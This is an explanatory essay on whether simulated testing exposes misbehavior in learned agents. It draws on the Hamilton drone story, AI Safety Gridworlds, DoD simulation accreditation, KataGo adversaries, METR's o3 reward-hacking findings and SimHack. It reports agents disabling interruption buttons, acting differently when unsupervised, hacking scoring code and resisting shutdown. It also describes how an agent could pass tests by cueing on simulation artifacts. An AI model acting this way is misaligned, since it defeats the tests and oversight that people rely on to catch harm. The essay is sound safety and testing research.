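# Can simulation-based testing reliably reveal misbehavior in learned agents?

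## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Simulation-based testing means running a system in a computer model of its surroundings to see how it behaves before anyone relies on it in the real world. Engineers use it for aircraft, weapons and road vehicles because a simulated crash injures nobody and they can repeat it as often as they like. They now also use it for learned agents, which are systems whose behavior comes from training, by reward or from data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An engineer can work out what a hand-written rule will do by reading it, but a learned agent's behavior usually sits in the numerical weights of a neural network, and reading those is of little help, so its makers have to watch what it does. The question is whether watching it in simulation will reliably show the harmful things it would do in use.

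### The drone story of May 2023

At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone assigned to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator gave the final go or no-go. In Hamilton's account, as quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, the drone earned points for each site it destroyed, but the operator sometimes refused permission. Hamilton said the drone killed the operator because "that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". When the trainers took points away for killing the operator, he said, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

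No such simulation took place. The Society added a correction on 2 June to say that Hamilton had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run any such simulation (Navy Times, 2023). Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, rated the claim false for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Full Fact, in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), could not find out where the thought experiment came from. Hamilton maintained that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

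In interviews for DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023), Jack Shanahan, a retired general who first led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, doubted that events could have happened as Hamilton described them. Paul Scharre, who writes on military AI, said that agents trained by reward do often surprise people, but mostly by taking directions literally or finding flaws in the scoring, and rarely because some higher understanding leads them to turn on a controller. But the mechanism in the story does not require such understanding. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison argue in *Enter the Matrix* (2017) that an agent trying actions at random can happen to disable its human operator and find that longer runs and more reward follow, without any notion of a stop button.

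Whether a simulation could show the drone killing its operator to score more points depends on how strikes are approved. The War Zone's reporter asked how the drone could fire on its operator at all if every strike required human approval, and Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* questioned whether the operator had approved the attack on himself. If the drone can fire only after a yes, killing the operator ends the approvals and the drone stops scoring. If the drone can ignore a no, ignoring it is the easiest way to score. Killing the operator raises the score only if the drone may fire unless it receives a no, and a no locks the weapon. The simulator must also give the operator a position on the map, let weapons strike that position, route the orders through a tower that weapons can destroy, and keep the mission running and scoring afterwards.

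### Reward, policy and how they go wrong

Reinforcement learning is training by reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, and its policy (the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions) selects an action. The simulator returns a new situation and a number, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high total reward become more likely. In the drone example, the reward is the points for each destroyed site, and the policy turns sensor data into steering and firing. The drone trains by flying thousands of simulated missions before a real one.

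Designers usually build the reward as a weighted sum of terms. In *BVR Sim* (2026), an open simulator for training air-combat agents, the terms include distance, altitude, missile launches and their outcomes, survival, and winning or losing. None of the terms concerns a human supervisor. The reward in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) is simpler and closer to Hamilton's. In two simulated ground battles, the agent gains 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and loses 10 for each of its own.

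Suppose Hamilton's drone worked under that scheme, with the operator counted as one friendly unit, and suppose the operator forbade three strikes in a mission. The drone would give up 30 points by obeying. If it killed the operator, it would lose 10 points but could then earn the 30. A 100-point penalty for killing the operator would make that a net loss, but destroying the tower carries no penalty and would still let the drone earn the 30 points, minus any it lost by making the detour. The designers would have to penalize, or physically prevent, every way the agent could silence the operator.

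The drone's attack on the tower would be a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward as written while defeating its purpose. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is right, but the agent competently pursues a wrong goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. If every radar in the training missions belonged to the enemy, the drone might learn to attack all radars, and in use fly skillfully to a friendly one and destroy it. Emergent misbehavior is the wider term for any harmful or unwanted behavior that nobody programmed and that arose from training or from interaction with the environment.

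A very small version of Hamilton's story has occurred. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from the AI company DeepMind, introduced a set of toy worlds, each a grid of at most ten cells by ten. In one, the agent must reach a goal through a corridor where, half the time, an interruption freezes it for the rest of the run. A button off the direct route disables the interruption. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, and each step subtracts 1. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which still uses this grid in its experiments, reports that the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour by the button takes 12. An agent that presses the button therefore always scores 38. An agent that takes the direct route scores 42 if nothing interrupts it and minus 100 if it stays frozen until the run ends at step 100, for an average of minus 29.

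Leike and colleagues trained agents in this world with two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. The A2C agent learned to press the button. The Rainbow agent was indifferent to interruptions, though this depended on a detail of how it recorded actions that an interruption had overridden. The agents behaved differently in the same world with the same reward, so a clean result for one learned agent is weak evidence about another trained with a different algorithm.

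The same suite also shows a failure of skill, which differs from goal misgeneralization. In a world with a bridge over lava, the researchers moved the bridge by one cell after training, and both agents ran into the lava or bumped against a wall until time ran out. Any observer could see this failure. An agent with a misgeneralized goal keeps its skill, so it looks sound in every test where the right and wrong goals lead to the same action.

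### Training in a simulator and testing in one

Developers train agents in simulators largely because agents need so many attempts to learn. In a case study in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021), researchers adapted a military simulator and ran 212,000 battles in 44 hours to train one artificial commander. Its side lost an average of 0.4 units, compared with about 4 under a commander that followed hand-written rules. Agents trained this way are also used on real hardware. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2024) describes Air Force test pilots who trained AI agents in classified simulators, and an AI-controlled F-16 that flew the Air Force secretary at more than 550 miles an hour.

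Testing an agent in a simulator is different from training it there, even when the software is the same. In training, an algorithm uses the simulator's output to change the policy. In a test, the policy normally stays fixed and people use the output to judge the policy. An agent may learn to exploit a flaw in the simulator during training, and if the testers then use the same simulator, the exploit will earn a high score again. To guard against a similar problem in agents that learn from data, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires independent test data that share no instance with the training data and that developers never see. The equivalent for Hamilton's drone would be missions, or a whole simulator, that its developers had never used to train it. The manual does not yet require this, because it expressly excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures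 for it mature.

US defense practice also separates developmental from operational testing. Developmental tests are used to find faults and check that the system meets its specifications while it is still being developed. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists emergent behavior among the things to test at this stage, to avoid costly rework. In an operational test, independent testers have typical users operate the system under realistic conditions to see whether it works in its mission. The system under test then includes much more than the agent. For cybersecurity, *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) extends it to operators, maintainers, network administrators and the help desk.

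A developmental tester might ask whether the drone breaks off within two seconds of being told no. An operational tester would ask whether a squadron using its own radios and operators can destroy missile sites with the drone while keeping control of it. Both kinds of test may use simulation. Before US testers rely on a simulation, it should go through verification, validation and accreditation, the procedure for deciding whether it is acceptable for a stated use.

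### Four conditions for a revealing test

A simulated test can reveal a misbehavior only if the simulated world contains an opportunity for it, the test reaches that opportunity, the tester recognizes the result as wrong, and the agent acts in the test as it would in use. If any of these conditions fails, the test misses the misbehavior and gives the same result as it would for a safe agent.

*Opportunity.* A simulated test can reveal the attack only if the simulator contains a tower that the drone can destroy, and destroying it stops the operator's orders. A programmer who wants a fast simulator may leave out the tower and pass the orders straight to the agent as a number at each step. Or the simulator may include a tower that weapons can't damage, or one whose destruction doesn't stop the orders. The builders don't have to foresee the attack, but they need some reason to include a working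 tower. They might do so to model radio coverage, and the strategy could then emerge. If the training simulator also lacked a tower, the drone had no chance to practice attacking one there, though it might still learn to do so later if it kept learning in the field.

*Reach.* If the operator approves every strike during the test, the drone has nothing to gain by attacking the operator. The number of refusals matters too. In the point scheme above, with a penalty of 100 for killing the operator, an agent that followed the score exactly would leave the operator alone through ten refusals in a mission and attack at eleven. A hundred test missions with three refusals each would never reveal this behavior. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) names unknown performance in untested scenarios as a central difficulty with AI components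 whose workings testers cannot inspect.

*Recognition.* Anyone reading the mission log would notice a dead operator. One destroyed tower among a dozen burning missile sites is easier to miss, and a reader could mistake it for stray damage or even good tactics, particularly because the drone's score would be high. Leike and colleagues could catch their agents misbehaving because they had written a second score for each toy world, hidden from the agent, that measured what the designers wanted. They had to tailor each of these scores to its world, and nobody has one ready for a real mission.

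Testers can also make the opposite mistake and interpret confusion as defiance. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reviews an experiment in which some language models kept a shutdown script from running. One of the thirteen models accounted for most of these cases. In a follow-up at DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting once the researchers told them exactly how to shut themselves down.

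*Same conduct.* The drone may behave differently in use simply because the real world differs from the simulator, a problem called the simulation-to-reality gap. An engineer who flew learned guidance on small quadrotors told Sandia Lab News that such methods often work badly on hardware because the simulator leaves out effects such as rotors slowing as the battery drains and one drone's airflow pushing another.

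An agent may also respond to signs of the test itself. In another of the DeepMind grids, the agent lost 30 points for taking a shortcut when a supervisor was present and none when the supervisor was away, and it could observe whether the supervisor was there. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut only when unsupervised. The drone would need only a reliable cue to behave differently in simulation. If simulated radio links were always clean and real ones were noisy, a policy that obeyed over clean links and attacked the tower over noisy ones would pass every simulated test.

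### Three views of what testing can settle

People who accept all four conditions still disagree about what follows from them. Those who build and train agents, and many developmental testers, tend to see simulation as the best place to look for misbehavior because it allows many attempts and harms nobody. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that her first thought on hearing Hamilton's tale was "this is why we test and why we test in a simulation". People close to operational testing are more inclined to think that only live tests with real users settle the matter. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gives them some support by arguing that technical measures of a system may not track how it performs in operations. Aircraft-control engineers and AI safety researchers often think that no testing suffices without run-time limits, in which a separate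 mechanism overrides the agent when it is about to break a stated constraint. Steve Wright, an aerospace engineer quoted in the BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*, said that designers always add a second, conventionally programmed computer that can "pull the plug" on the first. Leike and colleagues cautioned that a test suite can show that a problem exists but never prove its absence, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for override mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with. Official practice draws on all three views. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends extensive simulation together with run-time assurance, and treats both as preparation for the operational test.

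## How the US military validates and accredits a simulation

US law does not let the military judge a weapon on modeling and simulation (M&S) alone. *Statistical Methods Development Work for M&S Validation* (Miller, 2023) notes that an operational test must include live data, meaning measurements from real equipment. Simulated results may still fill the gaps that live tests leave, which can be large. *The Importance of M&S in Operational Testing* (McGinnity, 2016) describes a Navy test bed that estimates whether a ship can defeat a raid of anti-ship missiles. Safety limits restrict live tests of this kind, and no single test site can bring together all the defenses a ship would use in a real raid.

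The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) governs the verification, validation and accreditation of such simulators. It covers operational tests and live-fire tests, which measure how well a system survives attack and how well its weapons destroy targets. *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) sets definitions and minimum records for all military simulations. The department's *MIL-STD-3022* (2008) provides templates for a verification and validation plan and report, and for an accreditation plan and report. Different groups write these documents at different times, so a common format helps them share information.

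*M&S for Test and Evaluation*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), explains verification, validation and accreditation using a program that is supposed to add two numbers. Verification means checking that the program adds two numbers, and validation means checking that the sum is correct. Accreditation is the official decision that the program is acceptable for a stated use. For the drone in Hamilton's story, engineers would verify that the simulated radio link loses messages at the specified rate. They would validate it by comparing that rate with how often real links lose messages.

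### How the current rules came about

A National Research Council panel observed in *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (National Academies, 1998) that validation must meet higher demands as simulation moves from training people to evaluating weapons. DOT&E issued a memorandum on simulation in 2002, but in October 2015 McGinnity and Freeman's *Statistical Design and Validation of Modeling and Simulation (M&S) Tools* still found "little to no DoD guidance" on the science of validating the models used in operational tests.

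In March 2016, Michael Gilmore, then the director of DOT&E, issued *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation*. He had come across several models that testers accredited after looking at live and simulated data side by side and judging them "close enough", often without defining what that meant. He told the services' test agencies to use formal statistical tests where possible and to plan their data collection as carefully as they would plan a live test. He also called it "extremely dangerous" to apply a model's results to conditions significantly different from those in which testers had validated it.

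A second memorandum followed in January 2017. As Miller summarizes the two, DOT&E expects testers to run a simulator across its whole range of conditions, summarize its behavior in a statistical model, and quantify the uncertainty of its predictions. The 2024 manual replaced the memoranda of 2002, 2016 and 2017 and combined their main ideas into one procedure. It also bans testers from validating a simulator with the data used to build it, a rule absent from Gilmore's memorandum.

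### Planning the validation

The procedure starts with a statement of intended use. Under the Department of Defense instruction, this statement describes the problems the user wants to address, how the user will apply the simulation, and what kind of output it will produce. In DOT&E's sample statement, a "Big Weapon Model" will estimate how far a weapon misses its target, in support of one named developmental test. The sample also lists as a limitation that the model leaves out enemy countermeasures.

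A statement for Hamilton's drone might read: "The simulator will estimate how often the drone destroys its assigned missile site, in daylight, against one type of radar, with a working radio link." Testers need this statement because every simulator is wrong about something, and which errors matter depends on the use. A crude model of the radio link may be good enough for estimating fuel consumption but useless for estimating how the drone responds to a refusal.

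The next step is to set acceptability criteria, which specify how far simulated results may differ from live ones and how much uncertainty the testers will tolerate. For the drone, the criterion might be a simulated success rate within ten percentage points of the live rate. The operational test agency sets these criteria in its accreditation plan at the beginning of the process, because if it waited for the results, it could justify accepting whatever gap it found. The criteria determine how much live data the testers will need, since a small error takes more flights to detect than a large one.

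The manager responsible for the simulation then writes a validation plan in coordination with the agency. The plan lists the response variables, the outputs that testers will compare with live measurements. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) advises against using overall mission success, because a handful of live missions gives only a rough estimate of it. It recommends specific measures that strongly affect success instead, such as the range at which a radar detects an aircraft. Errors are also less likely to cancel out in specific measures. For example, a simulation whose radar detects aircraft from too far away and whose missiles miss too often could still produce the right success rate.

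The plan must also define the range of conditions over which testers will validate the simulator. It must describe any condition that could significantly influence the results but that testers will hold fixed or the simulator lacks. A simulator may be accurate in some conditions and poor in others, and averaging the results can hide this. McGinnity gives an example of four conditions in which simulated and live results differ by 6, minus 3, minus 6 and 3. The simulator is wrong in all four, but the average difference is zero.

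For the same reason, an accreditation covers one use in one region of the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the military expects to use the system. If testers validated the drone simulator for daylight flights over desert, its accreditation does not cover night missions over the sea. Approval for a developmental test also does not carry over to an operational one. Each new use needs its own accreditation, although DOT&E notes that testers can often build on earlier evidence and focus on what has changed.

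### Collecting live data

Under the Department of Defense manual, testers need data from live events whose conditions match those in the simulator and cover as much of the operating envelope as possible. They decide in advance how many trials to run by using a power analysis, which calculates how likely a given number of trials is to reveal an error that matters.

The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a missile whose miss distance has a standard deviation of 10 meters. In this example, an error in the simulator's average miss distance matters only if it is 5 meters or more. Testers who want an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-meter error, and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, need a little over thirty live shots, assuming they can run the simulator often enough to know its average precisely. With five or six shots, they would fail to detect most errors of that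 size.

Testers may not validate a simulator with data used to create, fit or train it. Suppose engineers adjust the drone's simulated air resistance until the simulator reproduces twenty recorded flights. It will match those flights well even if it is wrong about steeper turns or stronger winds, so the testers need other flights to check it. This rule affects the whole schedule because the manual also calls for a repeating cycle in which testers predict the result of a live event, carry it out, and use the outcome to improve the simulator. They can't then use the same event to validate the improved version.

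### Comparing the results and deciding

Simulated runs are usually cheaper than live ones, so testers can cover more conditions with them. The guidebook recommends space-filling designs, which spread runs across the whole range of conditions to catch unusual behavior that occurs in only a small part of it. As a rule of thumb, it suggests at least ten runs for each factor that varies. Analysts can then fit a metamodel, a simpler statistical model that predicts the simulator's output for conditions that weren't run. Once live results are available, analysts check whether they fall within the metamodel's predicted range, and whether those that fall outside it cluster in particular conditions.

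Many statistical comparisons start from the assumption that the simulator and the real world agree, and testers reject that assumption only if the data make it implausible. Failing to reject it does not prove agreement, because the testers may have collected too little data to detect a difference. The guidebook also describes equivalence tests, which start from the assumption that the two disagree and require the data to show that any difference is small enough to accept.

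Testers must then quantify the uncertainty in the simulated results, so that the people who decide on the weapon know how much risk they accept by relying on those results. The manual distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which comes from random variation, from systematic uncertainty, which comes from unknown but constant errors. More runs reduce only the statistical uncertainty. If the simulated radar's detection range is 10 percent too long, every run will contain that error.

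When live data are missing for part of the envelope, testers may study how sensitive the results are to changes in the inputs, compare the simulator with a more detailed model, ask experts to review it, or validate its parts separately. They may also extrapolate from conditions they tested if physical law supports it. They must report the resulting limitations, and the lack of live data may prevent accreditation for that region. In missile defense, for example, DOT&E reported annually from fiscal year 2010 that a lack of accredited models limited its use of simulation results in quantitative evaluations.

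Each military department has an operational test agency that decides whether to accredit simulations that support operational tests. Under *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the agency reports directly to the head of its service. This keeps the decision away from the program manager, who answers for the program's cost and schedule. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reviews the plans for the programs it oversees and analyzes the results independently.

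Testers wait until the simulator is accredited to carry out the runs for record, the simulated runs whose results will be used in the evaluation in place of missing live data. The accrediting agency must therefore decide whether to trust the simulator before it can see whether the simulator makes the weapon look good. DOT&E can waive this sequence for programs it oversees.

### Ten missions and a bad simulator

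Suppose the simulator predicts that the drone will succeed in 90 percent of its missions, but the true rate in live missions is 70 percent. If a squadron flies ten live missions to check the prediction, the chance of exactly nine successes is 10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3, or about 12 percent, and the chance of ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. So the squadron has about a 15 percent chance of seeing nine or more successes and concluding that the live missions confirm the simulator.

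The bad simulator would pass a standard significance test far more often. The test rejects the simulator only if a result at least as poor as the one observed would occur less than 5 percent of the time with a true success rate of 90 percent. At that rate, seven or fewer successes in ten missions would occur about 7 percent of the time, and six or fewer about 1 percent, so the testers would reject the simulator only after six or fewer successes. With a true rate of 70 percent, the drone would succeed at least seven times, and the bad simulator would pass, in about 65 percent of ten-mission trials. A power analysis before the trial would have revealed this weakness. With 25 missions, the testers could reject the simulator after six or more failures and would catch the error about 81 percent of the time.

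An equivalence test guards against accepting a bad simulator, but it needs more than ten missions. To show that the live success rate is no more than ten points below the predicted 90 percent, testers must rule out a true rate of 80 percent. A drone with that rate would succeed in all ten missions about 11 percent of the time, so even a perfect score would not rule it out. Fourteen straight successes would rule it out, but a drone with a true rate of 90 percent would manage that only 23 percent of the time. With so few missions, testers must choose between a test that passes most bad simulators and one that fails most good ones.

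### What changes when the agent trained in a simulator

The procedure assumes that the system under test has not been tuned to the simulator's errors. This was never quite true even of conventional software, because engineers adjust it after seeing how it performs in simulation. McGinnity reports, for example, that a Navy facility for simulating torpedo runs serves mainly to try out new software. But engineers make relatively few changes and can ask whether each one makes physical sense, whereas a training algorithm makes an enormous number, guided only by the score the simulator returns.

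Suppose the drone can approach its target through any of fifty valleys, and the simulator is accurate except that it wrongly hides the drone from enemy radar in one of them. Missions through that valley always succeed in simulation but succeed only half the time in reality. If the drone had a hand-written route planner that used all fifty valleys equally, its simulated success rate would be one percentage point too high, well within a ten-point criterion. Training in the same simulator would reward an agent for using the faulty valley on every mission, and if the agent learned to do so, its simulated success rate would be fifty points too high.

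The comparison with live data can still catch this error if testers fly the trained agent itself. Ten live missions would yield about five successes where the simulator predicted ten. Live data from human pilots or an earlier version of the agent would be much less useful. The Department of Defense manual encourages testers to gather live data throughout development, beginning with individual components, and requires them to match the conditions of live and simulated trials. Yet even under the same weather, terrain and enemy defenses, two policies can take different routes and so enter different parts of the simulated world.

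The cycle of predicting, testing and refining also becomes less reliable if developers retrain the agent between rounds. For a conventional system, each round of live data should bring the simulator closer to reality. But if developers correct the faulty valley and then retrain the drone, training may lead it to a different error in a part of the map that no live flight has covered. The testers would need new flights with the new policy. They also could not reuse their old estimate of uncertainty. The manual treats systematic error as constant, but in the example the same flaw shifts the success rate by one point under one policy and by fifty under another.

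A simulator can be accurate and pass validation without revealing that the agent misbehaves. If the response variables are detection range and the number of missile sites destroyed, testers can show that the simulator predicts both correctly without ever counting attacks on the communication tower. The requirement to describe conditions missing from the simulation helps only if somebody realizes that leaving out the tower could affect the results.

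The wide spread of simulated runs is more useful for catching the agent that leaves its operator alone through ten refusals and attacks at the eleventh. If testers vary five factors, the rule of thumb gives them fifty runs. If they think to include the number of refusals as a factor and spread it evenly from zero to twelve, seven or eight of those runs will include at least eleven refusals, and the attack would appear in the mission logs. A metamodel could still blur it, because many metamodels assume that results change smoothly between runs, and this agent's behavior changes abruptly.

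The ban on reusing data also has a gap, because it applies only to data used to build the simulator. It does not stop testers from evaluating an agent in the simulator where it trained. The companion manual on AI systems has a rule on unseen test data, but that manual excludes reinforcement learning. The minimum records under the Department of Defense instruction include the simulator's version, but not a list of the agents that developers trained in it.

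Other parts of the procedure make such overlap more likely. Manual 5000.102 directs programs to write contracts that give the government access to contractors' simulators, which saves money and lets testers draw on the contractor's expertise. If the contractor trained the drone in one of those simulators, an independent agency could test it in the same simulator without breaking any rule.

A separately built simulator offers less protection than it seems to if it shares components with the training simulator. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately, and many simulations draw on common representations of forces and terrain. The developers and testers might therefore use the same model of an enemy radar. An agent that learned to exploit a flaw in that model would score well in both simulators, and the agreement would look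 like confirmation. When testers lack live data, they may instead compare the simulator with a more detailed model, but that comparison cannot expose an error that both contain.

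## The case for simulation as the place to find misbehavior

To be accredited, a simulator must predict real results closely enough for a stated use. People who regard simulation as the best place to look for misbehavior set a lower standard. A simulator that overestimates the drone's success rate by twenty points would fail a criterion that allows an error of ten, but it could still show the drone flying off to destroy the communication tower. Engineers could then check the real drone for that behavior, using dummy weapons.

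Simulated trials are cheap and safe, and they can start from exactly the same point each time and leave a full record. Experience also supports looking for misbehavior in simulation, since most of the known cases in which agents earned reward in unwanted ways were first found in simulators or games.

### Strategies that appeared during training

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

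DeepMind (2020) explained the result as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for steps toward a goal so that it learns faster. These extra rewards can change which policy scores highest unless they are potential-based. In the simplest version, each extra reward equals the change in some measure of the agent's situation, such as its distance along the course. The boat would then gain points by moving forward and lose them by moving back, so a full circle would earn nothing, whereas under the actual rewards it gained points on every lap of the lagoon.

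Similar cases go back to the 1990s in digital evolution, where a program copies designs with small random changes, scores the copies and breeds from the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of such surprises. In one from 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. He expected the task to be hard, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force that could have killed a pilot on a real carrier, but the number was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator scored the landing as gentle.

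Automated search can also find bugs that people have missed in years of use. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved an agent to play the Atari game Q\*bert, and the agent found a sequence of moves after which the game stayed on the first level and kept adding points. This raised the best score by such programs from about 24,000 to nearly a million. People had played the game for decades, but even its original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

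A strategy of this kind can take a very long time to appear. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders gained a point when they were all out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. Neither team was rewarded for using the boxes or ramps. At first, the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use a ramp to climb into the shelters. Soon afterward, the hiders began to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area before building.

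The researchers expected this to be the last stage, but after 380 million games in all, the seekers began to exploit how the simulator handled movement. An agent could move itself even when it wasn't touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box could grip it and make it slide. The seekers brought boxes to the locked ramps, used the ramps to climb onto the boxes, and rode the boxes to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

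In the standard setup, the agents reached the ramp-locking stage after 132 million games and 34 hours of training. If each game took a minute with real robots, one set of robots would need about 250 years to play that many. This is a strong argument for simulation, but a shorter run can easily miss something. If the researchers had stopped at 200 million games, they would have seen no box riding. They also saw fewer of the stages when they varied the starting layouts less.

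All of these strategies arose while an algorithm was still changing the agent. They show that bad strategies can develop in a simulator, where people can observe them. To reveal a bad strategy that a finished agent has already learned, the tester has to find a situation that triggers it.

### An attack on a finished agent

One way to find such situations is to train a second agent, called an adversarial policy, solely to make the first one fail. Adam Gleave and colleagues did this in 2019 with simulated robots in contests such as wrestling. The adversary could often win just by provoking small changes in its opponent's actions.

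Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, which had trained by playing against itself. They trained an adversary by having it play against fixed copies of KataGo. The training used only the adversary's moves, so that it learned to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

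The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, and training it took 0.13 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then blocked this trick and repeated the attack. The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured it. It won 95.7 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72 percent when KataGo used ten million steps per move. This attack used less than 14 percent of KataGo's training compute.

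Most amateurs could beat the adversaries at Go. More test games against strong, ordinary opponents would mostly have confirmed that KataGo was excellent. KataGo blundered in these games rather than hacking a reward, but the case shows that a deliberate search can find serious failures in an agent that looks superb in normal use.

Go also suits this method unusually well. Go played in software is the real game, so there is no simulation-to-reality gap, and the rules determine whether KataGo has lost. Human experts could learn the ring trick and use it to beat several Go programs. For the drone, testers would first have to define what counts as a failure, then confirm in live trials that a failure found in simulation was real.

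Developers may be unable to remove a weakness even after finding it. KataGo's developer added positions from the ring attack to its training, and *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested the result along with two other defenses. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original adversary. But further training, which took just 8 percent of the compute used for the defense, raised that adversary's win rate from zero to 92 percent with only a slight change of strategy.

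For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and retraining for nine rounds. The final program beat the adversaries from earlier rounds in nearly all games when it could look ahead a little. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent as much compute as the program, still won 81 percent of games against it at 512 search steps per move. The third defense replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, but ring attacks also beat that program.

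Human players saw the new attacks as minor variations on the old one, and no harder to counter. The programs had learned to handle the examples without learning the general idea, and as of 2024, none of the three defenses had held up against a new search for attacks. Similarly, if the drone's developers trained it to leave the communication tower alone and it then passed the old test missions, that would be weak evidence that it would also spare a relay station that carried the same orders.

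### Language-model agents in 2025 and 2026

Agents built on language models do much of their work in software, so a test task can closely resemble a real one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave such agents programming and AI research tasks and reported the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It had already tried the tasks on people and AI agents to make the tasks hard to cheat on. In one task, OpenAI's o3 model had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The model wrote code that found and returned the answer the scoring program had already calculated. The code also disabled a function needed to measure its running time, so it appeared almost infinitely fast.

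METR found reward hacking by o3 in 0.7 percent of runs on a set of tasks called HCAST and in about 30 percent of runs on another set, RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests the rates may differ because o3 could read the whole scoring program in the RE-Bench tasks, though those tasks may also be harder. An average across many tasks can therefore hide a task on which the agent always cheats.

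Because METR could repeat a task, it could also check whether instructions changed the model's behavior. It ran one task 20 times with each of several wordings. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, had almost no effect. When the instructions said the work would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still hacked in 14 of 20 runs. METR concedes that o3 could probably tell the scenario was contrived, so it might act differently if it believed the stakes were real.

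In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) use simulation to forecast reward hacking before a training run begins. They simulate the training itself and predict the onset of hacking, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks. They trained small language models on programming problems that contained a known loophole. In the main experiments, they told the model that a function called run_tests() would judge its solution, but did not show it the function. The model could therefore write its own lenient version and get full reward for a wrong answer.

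For each problem, SimHack keeps three probabilities: that an attempt will be correct, that it will be a hack, and that it will be something else. At each step it draws simulated attempts from these probabilities and then updates them by a rule of the form

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β.

Here α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies and β adds new ones. Both depend on the attempts just drawn, so a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. The researchers fit the rule to a few real training runs. They can then change the order of problems, the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem, and simulate the new training recipe many times without training a model.

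SimHack, fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, predicted the median onset for eight recipes on a model with 4 billion parameters with an average error of 11.3 percent. Predictions based on five real runs of each recipe were off by 23.5 percent, because onset varies widely between runs. The correlation between the predicted and actual order of the recipes was 0.85 for SimHack and 0.67 for the five real runs.

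Both methods have an error of exactly zero on one of the eight recipes, which lowers their averages. The errors are probably zero because hacking never became dominant in that recipe and such runs count as having their onset at the final step. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is about 12.9 percent, still less than half that of the real runs.

Deng and colleagues used the forecasts to choose four orderings of the problems, and in real training the onset of hacking came 96.6 percent later on average than with four ordinary orderings. They also found that a model's initial rate of hacking poorly predicted when hacking would take over. But SimHack needs examples of the hack, a detector that labels them, and training problems from the same pool. Engineers who already knew that the drone could attack the tower might use a similar method to estimate when training would make the attack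 common. The method would not help them discover an attack they had not thought of.

### A record of what people noticed

These cases prove that simulation can reveal misbehavior, but they can't show how often it does. The detection rate is the number of misbehaviors found divided by the number that existed, and nobody knows how many existed. The 32 accounts in the digital-evolution collection would be 80 percent of the total if there had been 40 such cases, and 1 percent if there had been 3,200.

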